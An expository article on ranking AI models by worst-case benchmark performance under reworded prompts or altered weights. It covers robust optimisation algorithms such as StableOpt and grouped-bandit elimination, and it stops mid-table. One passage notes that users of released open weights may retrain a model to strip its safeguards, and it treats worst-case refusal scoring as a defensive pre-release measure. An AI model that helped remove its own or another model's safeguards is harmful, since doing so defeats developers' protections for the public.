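# Ranking AI Systems by Worst-Case Performance under Changes to Prompts or Weights

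## Nominal scores, worst-case scores and the rankings they give

People choosing between AI systems usually compare test scores and take the system with the highest one. Ranking by worst-case performance instead compares the lowest score each system gets when someone rewords its instructions or alters its internal parameters within stated limits. The two rankings can disagree sharply. The idea of preferring the option that keeps the highest value after an adversary has interfered with it comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that predates today's language models. It fits language models imperfectly, because robust optimisation usually limits the adversary's changes by distance, and a change of wording has no obvious size.

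### What a benchmark score averages over

The systems are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. A model's prompt is the text it receives, which may include standing instructions from the operator, a template for the answer and the question itself. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the usual score is the share of answers marked correct.

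A nominal score averages over questions but over little else, because any single run uses one prompt template and one temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes how these choices vary for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Popular testing libraries all use the same questions, but each wraps them in its own template, and only some templates ask the model to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two others and 1 in a fourth.

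A ranking compares candidates, where a candidate is a model, or a model with a given prompt and settings. Settings can affect results a great deal. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, changing the scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions) changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A candidate's nominal score is its average result on the test with nothing altered.

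### Why the score is a noisy estimate

A nominal score is uncertain even when the prompt's wording is fixed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the test's makers might have asked. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

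Scores can be unreliable even on large tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. Grouped questions, such as several about the same passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found a case in which the standard error that accounted for this grouping was three times the naive one. Technical faults can also affect scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found while calibrating an agent test called Terminal-Bench 2.0 that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing infrastructure, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

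How much of this uncertainty matters depends on what the score is for. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. The ranking of models with similar scores is therefore partly luck, even when the prompts stay the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, deals with this by reporting the size of the group of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

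### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three models take the same test under four wordings of the instructions, all with the same meaning. Wording 1 is the original. For simplicity, the example treats every score as exact.

| Model | Wording 1 (original) | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 88 | 61 | 82.75 | 61 |
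| B | 85 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 82.75 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 77 | 75 | 74 | 76 | 74 |

A perturbation is a change to a candidate's prompt or weights after somebody has chosen that candidate. Here each rewording is one perturbation, and "no change" counts as another. The perturbation set is the collection of all the changes the adversary may make, in this case the four wordings. A variant is one candidate under one particular perturbation, so the table holds twelve variants. Write *S*(*c*, *p*) for the score of candidate *c* under perturbation *p*, and *P* for the perturbation set. The worst-case score is then

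*W*(*c*) = min over *p* in *P* of *S*(*c*, *p*),

and max-min selection picks the candidate with the highest *W*(*c*). Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, define the corresponding choice for points in a numerical space, the ε-stable optimum.

The systems rank A, B, C by nominal score and B, C, A by worst-case score. Choosing A over B loses 19 points under wording 4, where A scores 61 and B scores 80. Choosing B over A loses 7 points if only the original wording is used.

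The worst-case ranking depends on which perturbations *P* contains. Without wording 4, the worst-case scores are 88, 82 and 75, and A leads again. Adding a perturbation to *P* can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so the minimum over four tested wordings is only an upper bound on the worst case over everything users might write.

In the table, the adversary chooses one wording for the entire test. An adversary who can choose a different wording for each question may lower the score further. Suppose a model faces ten questions in two wordings, and gets questions 1 to 8 right in one wording and questions 3 to 10 right in the other. It scores 80% with either wording, but it answers only six questions correctly in both, so an adversary who chooses question by question can lower its score to 60%.

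Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, for 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. This share was consistently lower than the original accuracy. The average accuracy over paraphrases typically differed from the original by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but this stability hid many changes on individual questions. For one small model, the majority verdict across wordings differed from the verdict on the original wording on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, leaving the accuracy exactly the same.

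### Falls, orders and best choices

Discussions of robustness often conflate how far a score falls, whether the order of the candidates changes, and whether the best choice changes. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

In the example, A's score falls by 31 points, B's by 5 and C's by 4. C's score falls the least, but C is still a poor choice because B scores higher under every wording. A small fall doesn't in itself make a model good, because the score of a model that guesses at random would hardly fall at all.

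Scores can also fall sharply without changing the ranking. If every nominal score in the table fell by 20 points, 92, 85 and 78 would become 72, 65 and 58. All three models would do much worse than their nominal scores, but a buyer who used those scores to pick the best model would still have chosen correctly. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, when they paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions and one scored higher, but the ranking barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that models had seen some of the older benchmarks during training, which would raise every score on the original wording together.

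The same prompt edit can lower one model's score and raise another's, so we can't assume that scores will fall together. In tests of instructions for simple word puzzles, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, replaced "excludes" with "lacks". The change lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. These models are old and small, but Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six newer open-weight models in 63% of cases.

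A change in the ranking doesn't always change which model is best. If three models' scores fall from 92, 85 and 78 to 80, 70 and 72, the lower two swap places but the first stays on top. When the leading models are close, a drop of a point or less can change the winner, as when scores of 85.0 and 84.5 become 84.0 and 84.2 (though on most tests a gap that small would be noise). Summary statistics for whole rankings are a weak guide to whether the top model changes. Lunardi and colleagues report values above 0.9 for Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical. But 34 models form 561 pairs, and with no ties a tau of 0.9 leaves about 28 of those pairs in reversed order, possibly including the top two. Conversely, the 63% in *Brittlebench* includes swaps at the bottom of the table, which a buyer can ignore.

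### Random and adversarial changes

Which of models A and B is better depends on how the wording is selected. If the four wordings occur at random and equally often, the models tie on average, as the table's average column shows. If wording 4 occurs less than a quarter of the time and the other three share the remainder equally, A is better on average. If an adversary sees which model was chosen and then picks the wording, B is better by 19 points.

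When wording varies at random, the appropriate score is an average over the wordings, weighted by how often each occurs. *Same Question, Different Answers* studies this kind of change, using paraphrases meant to reflect natural variation rather than induce failure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, also uses natural rephrasings. It estimates accuracy from 20 per question and finds that whether accuracy rises or falls varies by model and task. The minimum is the appropriate score when an adversary chooses the change. Bogunovic and colleagues describe random and adversarial uncertainty as complementary but distinct, and a method built for one carries no guarantee for the other.

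Even without a human adversary, the minimum is a reasonable figure for someone who has no idea how often each wording will occur, or for whom one period of poor performance does more harm than many good ones can offset. But it is pessimistic, and anyone with reliable data on how users phrase their requests discards information by looking only at the minimum.

### Changes to the candidate and errors in the test

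Here, a perturbation is a change to the candidate after it has been chosen. Errors in the evidence used to choose it are a separate problem. Bogunovic and colleagues make the same distinction in their own setting, where an adversary moves the point that the search returns. They distinguish this problem from work on outliers, where some measurements are highly unreliable, and from work in which the points sampled during the search are themselves uncertain.

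For language models, it is easy to confuse a fragile model with a faulty measurement, because either can make scores change when a prompt is reworded. Many tests use a second language model to judge the answers, and that judge has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the judge's prompt made top-ranked models swap places on a question-answering task. The models under test had not changed, so a buyer could not fix this by choosing a more robust model. The infrastructure failures that Anthropic found are also measurement faults, and better measurement fixes both problems.

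Treating the candidates unequally also distorts a ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. In its simulated leaderboards, one model gets its best prompt while the others get their default or worst ones, and the favoured model's rank changes. A developer who reports whichever prompt worked best during development can cause the milder version of this distortion, in which the other models use their default prompts, without intending to mislead. A worst-case comparison has to give every candidate's adversary the same powers to avoid a similar distortion.

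### Who needs a worst-case ranking

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A firm that sorts its own invoices with one fixed prompt template, and controls the model's weights, does not need a worst-case ranking over wordings. It should find the best template for each model, test it on fresh examples and compare the models' results. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers reporting a new model's general performance use the average over many paraphrases.

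Other deployers cannot control the wording, as when members of the public phrase requests to a chatbot however they like. Bogunovic and colleagues mention a robotics equivalent, in which engineers tune a set of parameters together and then lose control of some of them when the robot goes into use. For applications with prompts that users can see, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score: the model's best result multiplied by one minus the gap between its best and its average. On the invented numbers, this gives A 83.5, B 83.1 and C 76.4. A still ranks first because its one disastrous wording has only a limited effect on the average, and its high result on the original wording raises the score. A deployer who could not accept a score of 61 has to look at the minimum directly.

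The case for worst-case scores is stronger when a developer releases a model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that anyone who downloads them can modify them. Some users will compress the model to fit a smaller computer, some will train it further on their own data, and a few will try to remove its safeguards. If the score is the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses, the nominal score describes only the copy that the developer uploaded. Before release, the developer needs to know the lowest score over the modifications that other people have the resources to make.

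## Robust selection in kernelised bandits and the StableOpt algorithm

Max-min selection is easy when the whole table of scores is known, but harder when each entry requires a test, the results are noisy, and there are too many entries to test them all. Bogunovic and colleagues studied this second case for points in a numerical space, such as the settings of a machine. Their algorithm, StableOpt, has a guarantee on the number of tests it needs. The guarantee assumes that similar points have similar values and that the searcher knows beforehand which changes the adversary can make.

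The problem is a kind of bandit problem, in which a player learns which option is best by trying options one at a time and seeing only noisy results. In a kernelised bandit, the options are points, often infinitely many, and a function called a kernel links their values, so testing one point also gives information about nearby points.

### The unknown function and what a test reveals

An unknown function *f* gives a value to every point *x* in a domain *D*, a region of *d*-dimensional space. In each round the algorithm picks a point and observes its value plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After *T* rounds it reports one point.

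The kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures how similar two points are, scaled so that every point has similarity 1 to itself. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/(2*l*²)), where the length-scale *l* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If *l* is 0.2, points 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.61 and points 0.6 apart have a similarity of 0.01. The Matérn kernel, the other standard choice, adds a smoothness parameter ν and allows rougher functions when ν is small.

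Without some limit on *f*, its value could drop sharply between any two tested points, and no amount of testing would rule this out. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore assume that *f* has a norm of at most a constant *B* in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred on different points. This limits how rough *f* can be, because its values at *x* and *x*′ can't differ by more than *B*√(2 − 2*k*(*x*, *x*′)). If *B* is 1, two points with a similarity of 0.995 have values within 0.1 of each other. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2020) uses a calculation from earlier work in which the norm of a narrow spike of height *h* and width *w* grows roughly as *h*/*w*^ν under the Matérn kernel. With ν = 5/2, halving the width of a spike multiplies its norm by nearly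 six.

A Gaussian process, which is a model of an unknown function, turns the results so far into an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Write *k_t*(*x*) for the list of similarities between *x* and the *t* tested points, *K_t* for the matrix of similarities among the tested points, *y* for the list of results and *I* for the identity matrix. The posterior mean (the estimate) and the posterior variance (the squared uncertainty) are

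μ_t(*x*) = *k_t*(*x*)ᵀ (*K_t* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *y*,

σ_t²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k_t*(*x*)ᵀ (*K_t* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *k_t*(*x*).

Suppose σ is 0.1, *l* is 0.2 and a single test has returned 0.8. At the tested point, the estimate is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a distance of 0.2, the estimate is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 0.6, the estimate is close to zero and the standard deviation is almost 1, its value before the test. The results *y* appear only in the formula for the mean, so the variance depends on where the tests took place but not on their results.

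Confidence bounds are upper and lower limits between which the true value lies with a stated probability. Here they are

ucb_t(*x*) = μ_t(*x*) + √β σ_t(*x*) and lcb_t(*x*) = μ_t(*x*) − √β σ_t(*x*),

where β controls their width. The function *f* is fixed, not random, and the Gaussian process serves only as a device for calculating these bounds. Bogunovic and colleagues use an earlier result which shows that, if β in round *t* equals

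β_t = (*B* + σ√(2(γ_{t−1} + ln(e/ξ))))²,

then the true function lies between the bounds at every point and in every round simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − ξ.

The maximum information gain, γ_t, is the most information about *f* that *t* noisy tests could provide. It equals the largest value of ½ ln det(*I* + σ⁻²*K_t*) over all choices of *t* points. With σ = 0.1, a hundred tests of a single point give ½ ln(1 + 100/σ²), or about 4.6, while one test at each of a hundred unrelated points gives about 231. A low γ_t helps the searcher because a modest number of tests then leaves little to discover.

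### Broad peaks and narrow peaks

If the search reports *x*, the set of moves available to the adversary is

Δ_ε(*x*) = {*x*′ − *x* : *x*′ in *D* and dist(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε},

so ε is the size of the largest change and dist is the function that measures it. Both are known from the start. The worst-case score *W*(*x*) is now the minimum of *f*(*x* + δ) over all δ in Δ_ε(*x*). Max-min selection picks the ε-stable optimum, *x_ε*, and the ε-regret of any other point is its shortfall

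r_ε(*x*) = *W*(*x_ε*) − *W*(*x*).

If a reported point has an ε-regret of at most η, its worst-case score is within η of the best achievable worst-case score. Bogunovic and colleagues also cover unknown parameters and groups of points by choosing a suitable function dist, which need not be a distance in the mathematical sense.

With ordinary distance, seeking low ε-regret favours broad peaks. Suppose a function has a narrow peak of height 1.0, whose straight sides drop to 0.2 at a distance of 0.06, and a broad peak of height 0.8, whose straight sides drop only to 0.7 at that distance. For ε = 0.06, the worst-case score is 0.2 at the top of the narrow peak and 0.7 at the top of the broad one. If the adversary can move the point by less than about 0.017, the narrow peak is still the better choice, so the robust choice depends on an accurate value for ε. Christianson and Gramacy (2023) write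 in *Robust expected improvement for Bayesian optimization* that practitioners are naturally reluctant to commit to such a value in advance.

Christianson and Gramacy also show how an ordinary search behaves when minimising a function with a deep, narrow trough near 0.55 and a slightly shallower but much wider one near 0.15. Starting from ten tested points, a standard method called expected improvement concentrated its next ten tests at the bottom of the narrow trough and left the wide one thinly explored.

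### One round of StableOpt

GP-UCB, the standard algorithm for the problem without an adversary, always tests the point with the highest upper bound. This rule favours points whose estimates are high and points about which little is known, and over time it leads to the maximum of *f*. When that maximum sits on a narrow peak, it is the wrong point for the robust problem, and more tests only bring GP-UCB closer to it. Bogunovic and colleagues point out that other methods that look for the ordinary maximum have the same limitation.

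StableOpt replaces the single rule with two. In round *t* it does the following.

1. For every point *x*, find the lowest upper bound among the places to which the adversary could move it. Choose the point *x_t* for which this figure is highest.
2. Among the places to which the adversary could move *x_t*, find the one with the lowest lower bound. Call the move that leads there δ_t.
3. Test *x_t* + δ_t, not *x_t* itself.
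4. Add the result to the data and recalculate the estimate, the uncertainty and both bounds.

After *T* rounds, StableOpt finds the lowest lower bound in the neighbourhood of each point *x*_1 to *x_T*, using the bounds from the round in which it chose that point. It reports the point with the highest such value. Because it tested the perturbed positions, it may recommend a point that it never tested.

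The next table shows invented bounds for a case with two points to choose from, where the adversary can leave the chosen point where it is or move it to one neighbouring point.

| Position | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A, unmoved | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| A, moved | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B, unmoved | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B, moved | 0.20 | 0.90 |

GP-UCB would test A in its unmoved position, which has the highest upper bound. StableOpt chooses B, because A's worst-case score can't be above 0.60 while B's could be as high as 0.70. It then tests B in the moved position, where the lower bound is 0.20. If the value there is about 0.85, B's worst-case score is at least 0.60 and B is the right choice. If the value is about 0.25, further tests will lower the upper bound on B's worst-case score below A's, and StableOpt will switch to A.

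The first rule is optimistic and the second pessimistic, and the algorithm needs both. If it chose points by their lower bounds, it would tend to ignore unexplored regions, where those bounds are very low, and could stay in the first acceptable region it found. If it chose the adversary's move by upper bounds, it would test B in the unmoved position, where the upper bound is 0.70, and might do so repeatedly. The bounds there could narrow to 0.64–0.66 while the moved position remained untested, so B's worst-case score could still be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.66.

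Step 1 is hard to compute when the domain is continuous because it requires maximising a minimum. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest an approximate local search, which is practical because the upper bound is a known formula that can be evaluated without new tests.

### How many tests are enough

The main theorem states that StableOpt reports a point with an ε-regret of at most η, with probability at least 1 − ξ, once

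*T*/(β_T γ_T) ≥ *C*₁/η², where *C*₁ = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²).

The proof begins with a single round and assumes that the confidence bounds hold. The ε-regret of *x_t* is *W*(*x_ε*) − *W*(*x_t*). Because the true function never drops below the lower bounds, *W*(*x_t*) is at least the lower bound at *x_t* + δ_t, the point around *x_t* where that bound is lowest. Because step 1 chose *x_t* over *x_ε*, *W*(*x_ε*) is at most the lowest upper bound around *x_t*, and so at most the upper bound at *x_t* + δ_t. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the two bounds at that point, 2√β_t σ_{t−1}(*x_t* + δ_t). StableOpt tests this point, so each test reduces the uncertainty that limits the regret.

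The proof then adds up the limits on regret from each round. By a known inequality, twice the sum of the standard deviations at the tested points over *T* rounds is at most √(*C*₁*T*γ_T). Multiplying by √β_T and dividing by *T* shows that the average limit on the regret is at most √(*C*₁β_Tγ_T/*T*). The best round is no worse than the average, and the reporting rule identifies a round at least that good because it uses lower bounds that the algorithm can calculate. Requiring the average limit to be at most η gives the theorem.

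For noise of σ = 0.1, *C*₁ is about 1.73, so an accuracy of η = 0.1 requires *T* to be at least 173 times β_T γ_T. If *B* is 1, β_T is greater than 1. The information gain is at least ½ ln(1 + 100*T*), the amount gained by testing one point repeatedly, so the theorem requires more than 1,000 rounds even with the most favourable kernel. Bogunovic and colleagues used 100 or 120 rounds in their experiments. One of their test functions has values as low as −22, and with a kernel scaled as above, *B* must be at least the largest absolute value of *f*, which raises the requirement several hundred times further. They call the theoretical β_t overly conservative and set √β to 2 in all their experiments, so the theorem does not cover their reported runs.

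The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of tests grows. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows only as a power of ln *T*, and the required number of tests is of order (1/η²)(ln(1/η))^{2*d*}, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted regret therefore requires somewhat more than four times as many tests, and this multiple rises with the number of dimensions.

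### Narrow valleys and the limits of any algorithm

Bogunovic and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of tests any algorithm needs. For the problem without an adversary, the usual proof uses a function that is close to zero except for a narrow bump, and shows that finding the bump takes many tests. That construction fails here because the adversary would move any point on the bump to one where the function is close to zero, so every choice would be about equally bad.

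They therefore used an inverted function, which is nearly zero almost everywhere but has one narrow valley of depth 2η. Any point within ε of the valley's floor has a worst-case score of −2η, because the adversary can move it there. A point whose whole ε-neighbourhood is clear of the valley has a worst-case score of at least −η. The searcher has to know where the valley is to report a point far enough away.

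If the valley has width *w*, it could be in any of about *M* = (1/*w*)^*d* places. Telling a valley of depth 2η from flat ground takes on the order of σ²/η² tests in the right place, so checking every place takes on the order of *M*σ²/η² tests. The limit on roughness determines how narrow the valley can be, and so how large *M* is. For the squared exponential kernel, the number of tests needed is at least of order (σ²/η²)(ln(*B*/η))^{*d*/2}. For the Matérn kernel it is at least of order (σ²/η²)(*B*/η)^{*d*/ν}, which grows much faster because rougher functions can have narrower valleys. The lower bound for the squared exponential kernel nearly matches the number of tests StableOpt needs, except that the exponent on the logarithm is *d*/2 in the lower bound and 2*d* for StableOpt. For the Matérn kernel, the gap in 2018 was much wider.

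Cai and Scarlett identified a weakness in the construction. A valley makes only the points within ε of it unsafe. On a unit square with ε = 0.1, these points cover about 3% of the area, so an algorithm that runs no tests and reports a random point will pick a safe one about 97% of the time. The 2018 bound therefore applies only to algorithms that must succeed with probability very close to one.

Cai and Scarlett removed the weakness with a different family of functions. In the basic function, the adversary can push any point down to −2η except in a small safe region, so the right answer lies inside that region. Every other function adds one narrow spike inside the region that reaches down to −4η, which makes the region the worst place to be. An algorithm can't tell which kind of function it faces without testing where the spike would be, and a wrong guess in either case gives a worst-case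 value 2η below the best available. Any success probability above two thirds now requires the same number of tests, up to a constant factor. The bound also gained a factor of ln(1/ξ), which doubles when the permitted failure rate ξ falls from 10% to 1%.

### The experiments

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with four simpler methods, none of which has a guarantee for this problem. The first was GP-UCB. The second, Maximin-GP-UCB, chose points as StableOpt does but tested the chosen point itself, without StableOpt's pessimistic move. The other two used StableOpt's rule to decide which point to report, but one chose its test points at random and the other by GP-UCB.

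The clearest results come from a polynomial in two variables, evaluated on a grid of 10,000 points. Its maximum is 20.82, at (2.82, 4.0), but if the adversary may shift the point by up to 0.5, the worst-case score there is −22.34. The robust optimum is far away, at (−0.195, 0.284), and its worst-case score is −4.33, so choosing the nominal maximum gives an ε-regret of 18. The polynomial's value at the robust optimum is only about 0.8 when nothing shifts, so choosing that point over the nominal maximum raises the worst-case score by 18 but lowers the undisturbed score by 20.

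Each method began with the same ten random points and then ran for 100 rounds, with noise of 0.1. Averaged over 100 repetitions, StableOpt did much better than the others, which in later rounds reported points close to the nominal maximum. Bogunovic and colleagues had already fitted the kernel's parameters to 500 sampled values of the polynomial, so all the methods had information that a search starting from nothing would lack.

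A second experiment used a simulated robot that pushes an object towards a target. The algorithm chooses the robot's two position coordinates and how long it pushes, and the score is 5 minus the object's final distance from the target. The target could be in either of two places, so the robust goal was a push that scores well even for the worse of the two. Over 30 random pairs of targets, with 100 rounds each, StableOpt was noticeably ahead except in some of the earliest rounds.

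The film experiment looked for a group in which a user would like every film, so it scored each group by the film the user would like least. The adversary chooses the film within the group. The experiment used a public dataset of 1,682 films and 943 users, filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model and sorted the films into 80 groups. In results averaged over 500 test users, StableOpt was the only one of three methods to find the best group. Here Maximin-GP-UCB did choose a film for the adversary, but it picked the one with the lowest upper bound in the group, whereas StableOpt picked the one with the lowest lower bound. The comparison therefore directly tests the need for pessimism in step 2.

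One experiment used chlorophyll measurements from Lake Zürich, and the task was to find a rectangle of water with a high concentration throughout. The method that chooses test points by GP-UCB and reports by StableOpt's rule had the lowest regret in the early rounds. Later in the 120 rounds, StableOpt became the only method to report a nearly optimal point.

### Later bounds and rival methods

Newer estimates of the information gain improved StableOpt's guarantee for the Matérn kernel without any change to the algorithm. Cai and Scarlett found that the guarantee is still vacuous unless *d* is less than 2ν. This is because the theorem contains the product β_Tγ_T, and β_T itself grows with γ_T. The product therefore grows roughly as the square of the information gain, which in high dimensions is faster than *T*.

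Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, removed this obstacle with a different algorithm, robust-BPE, which starts with every point as a candidate and eliminates points in batches. Within each batch, it repeatedly tests wherever uncertainty is greatest among the surviving points and the places the adversary could move them. At the end of the batch, it drops every point whose lowest upper bound is below the highest of the survivors' lowest lower bounds. In the table of A and B, neither would be dropped yet, because A's lowest upper bound, 0.60, is still above B's lowest lower bound, 0.20.

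Robust-BPE chooses the tests within a batch using only the posterior variance, so the choice does not depend on that batch's results. This permits tighter confidence bounds, whose width no longer grows with the information gain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed regret after *T* tests falls from the order of γ_T/√*T* for StableOpt to √(γ_T/*T*) for robust-BPE. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in four dimensions, these bounds shrink as *T*^(−1/18) and *T*^(−5/18) respectively. Halving the bound therefore takes about 260,000 times as many tests with StableOpt and about 12 times as many with robust-BPE.

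The new rate matches Cai and Scarlett's lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, and it is also the best known rate for the problem without an adversary. Finding a robust point therefore takes about as many tests as finding an ordinary maximum. Tests within a batch can also run in parallel, and a million tests need at most six batches. A better guarantee doesn't ensure better results on real problems, however. Cai and Scarlett mention an earlier algorithm, SupKernelUCB, that made the same theoretical improvement for the ordinary problem but performed poorly in practice.

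Two further results concern the problem without an adversary. Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, raised the lower bound for points on a sphere to match the best algorithm up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on the dimension. The same paper gives a smaller upper bound on the information gain, which also tightens the robust guarantees that depend on it. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved that total regret over *T* rounds must be at least of order √(*T*γ_T/ln *T*) for every non-constant continuous kernel on any closed and bounded domain. Earlier lower bounds covered only particular families of kernels. For the robust problem with the squared exponential kernel, a gap remains between the lower bound that Ma and colleagues cite, where the logarithm has exponent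 *d*/2, and their upper bound, where it has exponent *d* + 1.

In *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, Weichert, Kister and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on StableOpt in practice by choosing each test for the information it should give about the robust optimum and the adversary's best replies. Their method had a lower median regret than StableOpt on nearly all of five synthetic problems, with 50 runs on each, and it also did best on robot pushing. StableOpt's results varied with the constant √β, for which they tried 1, 2 and 4. StableOpt sometimes settled too early on a point that was only locally robust, although its better runs often beat those of Robust Entropy Search. Robust Entropy Search has no regret bound, and they warn that its performance relies on a correct model of the function. The methods in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under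 Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) look for a point that stays good enough under perturbation instead of one with the highest worst-case score.

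## Ranking AI systems as a max-min problem with a limited test budget

In the theory behind StableOpt, the adversary moves the chosen point to a nearby point that the searcher could also have chosen. Choosing between language models is different, because rewording a prompt can't turn one model into another. Two other versions of the problem fit better. In the simpler one, each model is a group of variants, and the aim is to find the group whose worst member scores highest.

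Testing every variant in full is expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks. Repeating that comparison under 50 wordings would cost about $2 million, so a tester has to decide which variants to test with the most questions.

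### Candidates, perturbations and groups

Someone could still place models in a numerical space, for example by how similar their answers are, and run StableOpt there. Model A's worst-case score would then be the lowest score among models within ε of A. A strong model would do badly on this measure because a weaker model gives similar answers, even though no user can swap one for the other. The measure would also miss wording 4, the change that actually hurts A in the running example.

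Bogunovic and colleagues describe a version that separates the choice from the disturbance. The unknown function is *f*(*x*, θ), where the searcher keeps control of *x* but controls θ only during the search. The goal is the *x* that achieves

max over *x* of min over θ of *f*(*x*, θ).

For AI systems, *x* is the candidate and θ is the perturbation. StableOpt needs only small modifications, and its guarantee still holds if dist, the function that limits the adversary's changes, is zero between variants of the same candidate and greater than ε between variants of different candidates. The adversary can then change the perturbation but not the candidate.

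In the group version, the goal is the group *G* that achieves

max over *G* of min over *j* in *G* of *f*(*j*).

Each group is a candidate, and its members *j* are that candidate's variants. The candidates no longer need a common list of perturbations, which helps when a change to one model has no counterpart in another.

| What changes after selection | Suitable version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, from one list that applies to every model | max over *x*, min over θ | Each wording means the same thing for every candidate |
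| Prompts that an attacker tailors to each model | Groups | Each model has its own list |
| A numerical setting that the deployer picks and others may nudge | Original StableOpt problem | The nudged value is one the deployer could have picked |
| A setting that users control entirely | max over *x*, min over θ | The deployer's choice doesn't limit the users' choice |
| Weights, through compression or further training | Groups | Each model has its own modified copies |

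The original problem is hard to apply to weights. Rounding a model's weights does move it to a nearby point in a numerical space, but that space has one dimension per weight. StableOpt's guarantee for the squared exponential kernel involves ln(1/η) raised to the power 2*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is useless when *d* is in the billions. Models with different architectures also don't share a space. Using a finite list of modified copies avoids both difficulties, but the result then applies only to the modifications on the list.

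### Eliminating variants and groups

Wang and Scarlett (2021), in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, study the group version without a kernel, so a test of one variant gives no information about any other. On a benchmark, one test means putting one question to one variant and recording a 1 or a 0. Wang and Scarlett assume that only one group has the highest worst-case score, but they let groups overlap. For example, a deployer might choose between letting users set the temperature from 0 to 0.6 and letting them set it from 0.4 to 1. Both groups include every variant from 0.4 to 0.6, so tests of those variants count towards both.

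Their main algorithm, successive elimination, puts one question to every surviving variant in each round and updates the confidence bounds. It then makes two kinds of cut:

- It drops a variant whose lower bound is above the upper bound of another variant in the same group, because that variant can't be the group's worst.
- It drops a whole group if one member's upper bound is below every lower bound in some other group.

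The algorithm drops a variant with a very high score early, because that variant does not affect its group's minimum. It stops when one group is left.

To run this on the example of models A, B and C, we need a formula for the bounds. *BARS* (2026), a paper on finding a model's most common answer from repeated samples, gives one that uses Hoeffding's inequality. With *K* variants, *n* questions each and a total error probability of ξ, the bounds lie at a distance of

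√(ln(2*K*/ξ)/(2*n*))

on either side of the measured score. The bounds of two variants stop overlapping when the gap between their scores exceeds twice this distance, which requires 2 ln(2*K*/ξ)/gap² questions each. For 12 variants and a 5% error probability, that is 12.35/gap². Separating A's 61 from B's 80 takes about 342 questions per variant, and separating B's 80 from C's 74 takes about 3,430.

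If the measured scores equal the true ones, elimination goes as follows.

| Variants | Deciding comparison | Gap in points | Questions per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wording 1 | A's 92 with A's 61 | 31 | 128 |
| A, wording 2 | A's 90 with A's 61 | 29 | 147 |
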